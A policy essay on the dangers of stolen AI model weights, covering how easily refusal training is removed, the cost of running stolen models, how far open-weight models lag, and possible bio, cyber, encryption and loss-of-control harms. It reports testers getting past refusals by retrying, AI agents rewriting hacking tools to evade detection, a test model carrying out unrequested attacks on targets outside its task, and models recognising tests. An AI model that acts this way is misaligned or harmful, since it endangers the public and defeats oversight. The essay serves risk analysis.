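A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. The only one of these safeguards left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI writes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a guide by an internet security engineer, adds that reversing it reduces current models' abilities very little. Uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available.

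This evidence comes from open-weight models, since outsiders can't experiment on the weights of closed ones. But closed models also store their refusals in the weights, so there is no obvious reason why removing them from a stolen model would be much harder. A thief may not even need to change the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

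Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is a more durable protection, because a thief can't extract knowledge that the model never had, though he could still supply it himself if he can find it. This approach protects less against hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much of the same skill that makes a model a good programmer.

A developer that discovers a weakness in its safeguards can fix it for all its customers at once, but it can't fix a stolen copy. Rescorla points out that techniques for removing refusals keep improving, so people may one day remove them from a model that its developer considered safe at release. A thief who can't remove the refusals today can keep the file until better techniques are available.

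The developer also can't get a stolen model back. AISI describes the loss of control after an open-weight release as permanent, because anyone can download the weights, pass them on and run them unmonitored. After a theft, there may at first be only one stolen copy, and police who catch a burglar within hours might recover the drive. But nobody could prove that the burglar hadn't made another copy, and a foreign intelligence service that stole the model wouldn't return it.

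### What the thief still lacks

To run stolen weights, a thief needs engineers who can split a very large model across a group of chips and keep it working. For a popular open-weight model, free software and instructions already cover much of this work, which is partly why Rescorla expects well-funded attackers without AI expertise to manage it. A stolen closed model may come with neither, and if its design is unusual, the thief's engineers have to write the software themselves or steal it too.

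A thief also needs tools that let the model act, for example by searching code and testing its own attacks, and these can matter more than the choice of model. Drew Dennison, the chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep, says in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the largest differences in his company's tests were between a model given only a prompt and one running inside good supporting software. A thief with excellent weights but poor tools could therefore get worse results than a paying customer with good tools.

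A stolen model also stops improving unless the thief can improve it, while other developers keep improving theirs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace still holds, a rival needs about 30 percent less computing power than the original developer to match its model if the rival starts four months later, and about 65 percent less if it starts a year later.

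The know-how behind those improvements is the most valuable thing missing from a stolen file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as a separate target, with its own five security levels and list of 44 attack methods. They divide the know-how into methods for a model's main training, for improving the model afterwards, and for running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it.

The RAND study illustrates the difference between stealing know-how and stealing weights with a well-known training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Someone who stole this idea before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made every model they later built much more useful.

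A small group may not need the weights if it can steal a company's methods for improving a finished model. These methods are fairly cheap to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that they could let small teams, or even individuals, increase the abilities of models that anyone can download. Stealing them could therefore make a free model more dangerous even if the company's weights stayed secure.

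### How many chips would it take?

The sizes of the best closed models are secret, but open-weight models give some idea. GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI by CNAS, an American security think tank. At two bytes per weight, that is about 1.5 terabytes, so two terabytes is a reasonable guess for a frontier model, though some may be much larger.

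NVIDIA's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Fifteen of them could just hold a two-terabyte model, but running the model also requires memory for the text being processed, and servers usually contain eight chips. A thief would therefore want two servers, with 16 chips in total. If the thief stored each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes, the model would fit comfortably on one server, though it would usually be somewhat less accurate.

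The thief could run thousands of copies on far fewer of these installations. Each one can serve many AI agents at once, because chips that have loaded a weight for one calculation can use it for many others at almost the same time. The estimates below assume 50 agents per installation and a rent of $4 per chip per hour. Both are round figures for illustration, and the real ones could easily be half or twice as high.

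| What the thief wants to run | H200 chips | Rent for a year | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One installation with compressed weights | 8 | $280,000 | A crime syndicate, a small company or a rich individual |
| One installation at full size | 16 | $560,000 | The same |
| 5,000 agents on 100 shared installations | 1,600 | $56 million | States, large companies and perhaps a few criminal groups |
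| 5,000 separate installations | 80,000 | $2.8 billion | A few states and the largest technology companies |

Even heavy use can be fairly cheap for a paying customer. At $85 each, 5,000 of AISI's longest attempts would cost $425,000. Each attempt could cost a thief more, because a thief with a few rented servers may not be able to keep the chips busy all day, as a commercial provider can.

These costs limit what a small group could do with a stolen model, but they don't stop it from using one. RAND puts the budget of the strongest criminal and terrorist operations at $1 million, and a full-size installation would cost about $47,000 for a month. The group would have to rent the installation, and a large order leaves a record of payments and logins that could help the police. But cloud companies don't routinely look at what their customers run, and the thief could use a false identity or hijack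 someone else's machines.

A leading state would have no trouble with the smaller amounts. China might struggle more than the United States to run a stolen model on a huge scale, since American export rules limit its access to the best chips. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the head of a security company argued that China lacks the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and CNAS notes that GLM-5 is compatible with chips from China's Huawei. Engineers could probably adapt a stolen American model to such chips with some effort.

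### How far behind are open-weight models?

One reason to doubt that theft matters much is that a model as good as the stolen one will soon be free. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of general ability. On this index, the best open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Others have made similar estimates. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch index for hacking skills alone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, includes an older estimate.

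| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to break into without help. The network AISI describes in most detail requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5,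 released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them. They also had no defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how likely they are to succeed against a real company.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models have been catching up. One reason is that matching an earlier result takes fewer resources than reaching it first. By Epoch's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and released it less than six months later with a score about two points lower. Epoch calls its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the difference between them. Some open-weight developers also save work by training their models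 on closed models' answers.

But four months may understate the gap. Epoch also puts it at eight points on its index and compares this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests, and those who are behind may be more tempted to do so.

People without special chips have to wait longer for a model as good as the stolen one. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched frontier models within a year on the tests it used. By that measure, a lone amateur would have waited at most a year.

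### What a few months are worth

The value of a stolen model depends on when the thief gets it. Suppose a developer uses a new model privately for two months before selling it, and a free model matches it five months after it goes on sale. Someone who steals it on the first day has seven months before the free model appears. If the thief has to send out two terabytes at 1 megabit per second to avoid notice, and can't compress them, the transfer takes 185 days and leaves less than one month. So if a free model will soon match the stolen one, limiting outgoing traffic enough to delay the thief by half a year is almost as good as preventing the theft.

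Defenders can use those months to find and fix security bugs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this sort of work. If a hostile group had stolen Mythos Preview on the day it was ready, they could have started looking for the same bugs when Mozilla did, or earlier.

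A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them by itself. By October 2026, Epoch AI had done something similar with GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next open-weight model. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Attackers don't need to steal a model to do this, and a head start of a few months is of little use to an organisation that takes a year to update its machines.

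In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Lambert describes a rush of critical software flaws nicknamed "Black October". He reports that the specialists responding to attacks were under strain, but he takes their effort as a sign that the system was working. He also expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, defenders could use every month they can get, and a theft that left them less time would do real damage.

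The lag is also a poor guide to models that developers never put on general sale. All these estimates depend on comparing known models, and some of the most dangerous models were sudden jumps in capability. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Mythos Preview is best known for turning suspected flaws into working attacks, and Dennison told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close to that."

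Epoch's work with GLM-5.3 came only a few months later and suggests that part of Mythos Preview's advantage lasted about half a year. It doesn't prove him wrong, because a published fix points to the flaw, and finding an unknown flaw is harder. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. A thief who took Mythos Preview in April 2026 would therefore have had a large advantage at first and a much smaller one a year later.

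That assumes somebody releases the weights of an equally capable model. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety tests with selected security companies, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If open-weight developers start holding back their most dangerous models for longer, or permanently, the lag will grow and theft will become more valuable. A government may also have better models than outsiders know. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models that it keeps private. If so, its intelligence services would gain less from stealing an American model than the published figures suggest.

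A skilled thief can extend his lead by building on what he took. He can train the stolen model further, study its design, and use its answers to train a new model without needing fake accounts or facing limits on the number of questions. He also sees the model's full reasoning, which developers such as Anthropic hide from customers. A large Chinese developer could plausibly turn a lead of a few months into a lasting improvement in its own models, but a terrorist group couldn't, so its lead would shrink from the first day.

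A thief can use a stolen model without safeguards, which gives them an advantage over a paying customer but hardly any over someone with an open-weight model. This advantage matters mainly when a developer sells a dangerous model under close supervision and nobody has released the weights of an equally capable one. The thief then gets at once the abilities that the developer was releasing slowly to people it had vetted.

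CNAS argues that people should judge models by what they can do instead of by how far behind they are. By that standard, if free models already have the ability needed to build a certain weapon, stealing a better model adds little to the danger from that weapon. If only one closed model has that ability, stealing it gives the thief something no free model offers, even if the free models are just four months behind. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so its results can't show where free models stand in biology or chemistry.

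### Resilience instead of secrecy

Some people conclude that society shouldn't rely on secrecy. Rescorla argues that it isn't practical to stop skilled users from misusing AI, because open-weight models are already good enough for many attacks, users can remove their refusals, and nobody can recall them once they are released. As these models improve, so will the tools of well-funded attackers. He concludes that society has to manage the effects of misuse instead, for example by limiting the damage a compromised system can do or making it easier to prove that a picture is genuine.

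Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, goes further and sees openness as a defence. His company used GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

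Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated. In the same article, he argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. WannaCry is evidence for this, since it spread among computers whose owners hadn't installed an available fix.

Rescorla's case is strong for abilities that are already freely available, but weaker for an ability that exists only in a closed model. He accepts that the best models are closed, and that attackers using open ones need their own computing power and get results slightly behind the frontier. His argument is compatible with developers guarding their weights well, which would give people more time for the work he recommends.

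How much a delay of four to seven months helps depends on how long the defensive work takes. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs in a month and can send the fixes to most of its users automatically. Replacing the old control systems of a power grid, or preparing to make vaccines against an unknown disease, takes years. For dangers like those, the delay is useful but far too short, and preparations would have to begin long before anyone builds the dangerous model.

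## Which harms could reach catastrophic scale?

The holder of a stolen model could use it to make a biological or chemical weapon, attack the computers that run essential services, or break the encryption that protects other people's secrets. A government could use it to gain power over its rivals or its own citizens. Any holder could also lose control of the model.

### Biological and chemical weapons

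The largest death tolls that people think a stolen model could cause involve contagious diseases, because these spread by themselves. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so a bigger attack takes more material. If every infected person infects two others within five days and nobody intervenes, one case leads to about a thousand new infections in the tenth round, 50 days later, and about a million in the twentieth. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

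The difficult part for an attacker comes before the release, in choosing an agent, obtaining or making it, and producing it in a usable form without getting caught or falling ill. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese sect with trained scientists, worked on botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s but is not known to have killed anyone with either. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study published by CNAS, stressed that such work depends heavily on hands-on skill that written instructions don't convey. A model that can help with failed experiments, as an experienced colleague would, might partly make up for a lack of that skill.

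Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its best models more strictly because it could no longer rule out that they had reached CB-1. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

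"Could not rule out" is a weak claim, and the best experiment so far suggests that the help from AI was modest. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The participants attempted tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

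The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though the difference also fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

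With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time if AI had doubled the 6.6 percent success rate, and about two-thirds of the time if AI had tripled it. The result is good evidence that 2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they did not help the most able novices.

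In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. This is consistent with the trial's result, because the trial tested beginners using models released about a year before Mythos 5. Beginners lack laboratory training and may not know which of a model's suggestions to trust. A well-resourced group has people who can do the laboratory work and may only need help with planning or with a problem outside their specialty.

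Results also depend on the kind of test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those written with only the internet. A model can evidently improve a plan a great deal without enabling a novice to carry it out. Anthropic's two statements about Mythos 5 are compatible for a similar reason, since a model could save an expert team months of work on a known weapon but be unable to help that team design something far worse than COVID-19.

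The June statement increases concern about theft more than the trial reduces it. The novices CB-1 describes are the people least able to steal a model from a data center, while well-resourced groups are much more likely to have that ability. But a state with a weapons program already has experts, so a model would help it less. The most dangerous holder would be a group that had trained biologists and a reason to kill indiscriminately, and that had obtained a copy someone else stole.

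Nobody has publicly shown that a model enabled anyone to complete the physical work of making a mass-casualty weapon, and no published laboratory trial appears to have tested the models of 2026. Anthropic also had to base its judgement about Mythos 5 on an estimate of what hostile experts could do, without watching them try.

### Cyberattacks on essential services

A stolen model can lead to mass harm more directly through cyberattacks, because it can carry out much of the attack itself. An attacker can use it to find security flaws, break into networks and spread through them. To kill people, the attacker must then reach critical systems, such as those that run power stations or hospitals, and keep them out of action long enough.

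In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. A model can meet this standard by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened systems given only a broad goal. A person who could give the model a goal and leave the method to it would need far less skill than hackers do today.

In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at the simulated 32-step company network it also used to test open-weight models. Mythos Preview took over the entire network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview didn't complete a second simulation, of an industrial plant's control system, in April, but AISI reported in May that a newer version had.

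Suppose an attacker wants to bring down ten power companies at once, and each has a network as weak as that of AISI's simulated company. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of bringing down all ten is about one in 170,000 with one attempt at each company, and about 16 percent with five. A thief who can run many copies of a model can keep trying. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody responds to failed ones. AISI's networks had no defenders, whereas a real company that notices a failed attack can change its passwords, disconnect machines and warn the other nine.

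An attacker with complete control of a power company's computers may still cause only a short power cut. In December 2015, Russian hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies remotely opened circuit breakers and left about 225,000 customers without electricity. Staff went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. To cause a national outage lasting weeks, an attacker would have to do this at many companies with different equipment, and also either destroy parts that take a long time to replace or keep the operators from restarting the grid.

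Such an outage could be catastrophic by either published definition. An accidental blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in North America, mostly for a day or two. Epidemiologists later linked it to about 90 additional deaths in New York City. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge imagined an attack that damaged 50 generators and left 93 million Americans without power. They estimated that it would cost the economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. These figures indicate the damage a successful attack would do, but not whether a model could carry one out.

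An attacker can hit many companies at once if they all use the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update quickly, and most machines were working again within days. Someone who used a stolen model to find a flaw in equally common software could try to disable as many computers permanently. The NotPetya attack came fairly close to this in 2017, using a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

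Real misuse has so far looked more like theft than sabotage. Anthropic describes Russian spies who used Claude to monitor whether security software could detect their hacking tools. When it could, AI agents rewrote the tools until the software no longer detected them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government body. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, they extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The closest these cases came to physical harm was the hackers' claim that they could control the current in an energy company's electric-car chargers.

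These attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, so an attacker with the best model and no safeguards could do more than these cases show. The cases do show that small groups can now attack many organisations at a speed that used to require a large team. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expect the trend to continue. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued by the agencies' leaders in June, warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months rather than years. CyberScoop points out that the statement cites no secret evidence for this.

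Strong evidence shows that models can break into poorly defended networks, and good evidence shows that criminals and spies use them. There are no public examples of AI-run attacks causing long physical outages, and very few of human hackers causing them. Such attacks may be rare partly because criminals want to be paid and states fear retaliation. A stolen model would not change those motives, but it could give the same ability to people who don't want money and don't fear retaliation.

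### Breaking encryption

Most secure communication on the internet depends on public-key cryptography, in which each user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use a person's public key to encrypt a message to her or check her digital signature, but only her private key can decrypt the message or produce the signature. The link between the two keys is a mathematical operation that must be easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. In the widely used RSA system, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but no known method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Anyone who found such a method could work out private keys from public ones.

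Large quantum computers, which don't yet exist, could solve the math problems that RSA and other common cryptographic systems rely on. The American standards agency NIST therefore published replacements in 2024. These are known as post-quantum cryptography and rely on different math problems. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

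Many people confused two pieces of news about AI and cryptography that appeared within three days in late 2026: a set of four papers by Anthropic, and an announcement that AI companies had privately told the American government about other weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article, quotes an American official who confirmed that the government's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in the papers.

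| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | November 30, with full details | December 2, without details |
| Who found them | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | OpenAI and Anthropic separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some of the cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
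| Practical use today | None | No immediate and widespread threat, according to the government |

One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum method that would be faster than earlier ones on lattice problems far larger than those in actual use, but is much slower at real sizes. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers said the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers expects others to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether anyone can ever make it practical. The panel still recommended moving to the new quantum-resistant standards, because the older systems are much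 easier for a quantum computer to break. A thief would gain nothing by stealing these papers, since anybody can download them.

The undisclosed weaknesses matter more here. On December 2, the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said the companies' discoveries, alongside existing worries about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director judged in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

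The two statements are compatible, because a weakness can be serious for a military network that must keep secrets for decades without putting this week's bank transfers at risk. The Paypers reports that the agencies that issued the joint statement expect such AI abilities to become widely used, including by criminals and hostile states, and want industry to upgrade before then.

In a joint statement that OpenAI published on December 5, the companies added that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. They said they would not publish their methods, and that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Their willingness to bring forward such an expensive job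 by years is some evidence that they take the findings seriously.

A theft would matter because replacing encryption takes years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, American agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Someone who stole the attack methods, or a model able to find them again, might be able to use them against systems that have not yet switched.

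Some of the damage could be to data encrypted years earlier, since the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this danger as an inequality. Information is at risk if x + y > z, where x is how many years it must stay secret, y is how many years its owner will take to replace the encryption, and z is how many years an opponent will need to break it.

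Suppose that in December 2026 an agency is four years from finishing its encryption upgrade, and its messages must stay secret for ten years. The old encryption then has to hold for 14 years, until the end of 2040. If a foreign service steals a working method for breaking that encryption in December 2027, it could read whatever it had already recorded, as well as new messages for another three years. Replacing the encryption after the theft would protect later messages but not the ones already recorded.

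Forged signatures could be worse than exposed secrets. Computers accept an update because a valid signature shows that the update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge signatures could send destructive software to a very large number of machines without breaking into the manufacturer. The NSA warns that some devices check signatures in firmware or hardware that is difficult to change, so their owners may have to replace the equipment. Forged updates are the most plausible way for broken encryption to lead to deaths, because they could be used to attack essential services. A model might also carry out such attacks by other means.

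Code-breaking methods are easier to steal than the model that found them, because a mathematical attack may fit in a few pages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that new methods at the AI companies may be vulnerable to theft. It also quotes Philip Reiner, head of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, saying that the companies need to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become." The two companies that found the weaknesses have defences at or just below SL3, according to the Financial Times' sources.

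The government may share this concern. According to Faisal (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed the report.

Outsiders cannot tell how much a thief would gain, because nobody has said which systems the weaknesses affect or how much computing power an attack would take. People who know more disagree, at least in tone. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal", according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. An American official said that bank accounts were not being drained and that people didn't need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Officials have good reason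 to prevent a panic, and Cloudflare sells services that help customers make the upgrade.

A rival could also find the same weaknesses without stealing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic found theirs separately, which suggests that the discoveries don't depend on one company's secrets, and according to their joint statement, American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. In that case, the theft would bring the danger forward by the time the rival would have needed to find the weaknesses itself. Even a year could be valuable to an intelligence service that had a large archive of encrypted messages or wanted to attack before its targets upgraded.

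### State power, racing and loss of control

The remaining dangers come from how a theft would affect the balance of power and the way people develop AI. The case for them rests almost entirely on argument, because no government has yet gained a decisive advantage from AI and no model has permanently escaped its owners.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that much more capable AI would bring overwhelming military power, and that China could obtain such AI by stealing it from poorly guarded American companies. Stolen AI could also enable repression. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observed that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI that could do their work would remove that check on power. The study mainly concerns leaders who misuse AI developed in their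 own country, but a dictator with a stolen copy would have the same opportunity without first building an AI industry.

Anthropic's cases of misuse already include milder repression, in which people used Claude to build surveillance systems that identify and monitor dissidents. However, a government doesn't need the world's best model to search recorded calls or recognise faces, and open-weight models can do much of this work. A stolen model would make a decisive difference only if it could replace people on a scale that open-weight models could not.

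Several scholars doubt that a stolen model would bring lasting power. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in a 2019 article on China's armed forces that modern weapons are very hard to copy, even with stolen designs, because so much of the knowledge needed is in the heads of the people who build them. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues more broadly that countries have risen more by spreading new technologies through their whole economies than by having them first. The Gillis' argument applies less well to model weights, which a thief with chips and engineers can run without changes. Ding's argument applies quite well, because a government that stole a very capable model would still have to rebuild its army or economy around it.

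A theft could also make the victim more reckless by shrinking its lead. A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for testing, and Aschenbrenner considered such a lead essential to getting safety right. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this reasoning mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team gives up some of its capability for safety. The team with the most capability left wins the race, and its safety level s, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

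If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to s = Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to cut its own safety and overtake. Here Δ is the leader's lead over the second team, and e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and at lower values it considers a rival's victory less bad than a disaster. When e is 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a 60 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the chance falls to 20 percent. But if e is only 0.25, a lead of 0.2 still allows an 80 percent chance.

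These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. The result depends heavily on how much the competitors fear each other, and on the assumption that safety always slows development. Developers have sometimes slowed down despite strong competition. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* reported that OpenAI was delaying GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. A theft by a hostile government would probably make such delays harder to defend, although it could also persuade politicians to require better security and oversight.

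A thief might also lose control of the stolen model. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, combines this danger with that of an AI race. In the scenario, China steals the weights of a leading American model, its rivalry with the United States intensifies, and an American company keeps developing its AI despite signs that the AI is deceiving it. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Most of the danger in that story comes from the American reaction to the theft rather than from the stolen copy.

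A thief is likely to be less careful with a model than its developer. He lacks the test records and the staff who know how the model tends to behave, and he has probably weakened its training to refuse. In September 2026, AISI reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief who gave a similar model real tools and a vague instruction could start an attack that he didn't intend.

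Developers don't fully understand their models. Axios reports that after the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from very low to low. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of one internal model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. A thief would find these problems harder to manage than Anthropic does.

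Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, and they argue that ordinary security measures and human oversight can keep systems under control. They also think attempts to restrict AI to a few organisations are fragile, since one leak can defeat them, and they prefer to make society more resilient. Their case for slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and ministries, but less so for a criminal or an intelligence service that can use a stolen model the same day without anyone's approval.

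An agent that escapes from a careless thief would need powerful chips to run on, which defenders could look for and shut down. A permanent loss of control therefore requires much more than an unauthorised attack. The model would have to keep obtaining hardware and outwit the people trying to stop it, which no experiment has demonstrated outside a laboratory.

### Which harm is best supported, and which could be worst?

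The table ranks the four harms by how well the evidence supports a path from a stolen model to catastrophe, and by how many people would die in the worst plausible outcome. Both rankings are judgements, and they differ greatly.

| Harm | Strength of evidence | Size of worst case | What the evidence consists of | What the worst case would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 | 3 | Tests on simulated networks and many real intrusions, but no long AI-caused outage | Weeks without power or other essential services across a large country |
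| Biological and chemical weapons | 2 | 2 | A randomised trial with little effect on novices, and a developer's warning about stronger groups | A pandemic deadlier than COVID-19 |
| Code-breaking | 3 | 4 | Confirmation by two companies and the government, with the details secret | Exposure of decades of secrets, and forged updates that disable vast numbers of machines |
| State power, racing and loss of control | 4 | 1 | Scenarios, simple models and a few early incidents | Lasting tyranny, a great-power war or the end of human control |

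The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because investigators have watched models do most of the necessary steps. Cyberattacks also reach the lower thresholds for catastrophe most easily, since causing a billion dollars of damage is much easier than causing a national blackout.

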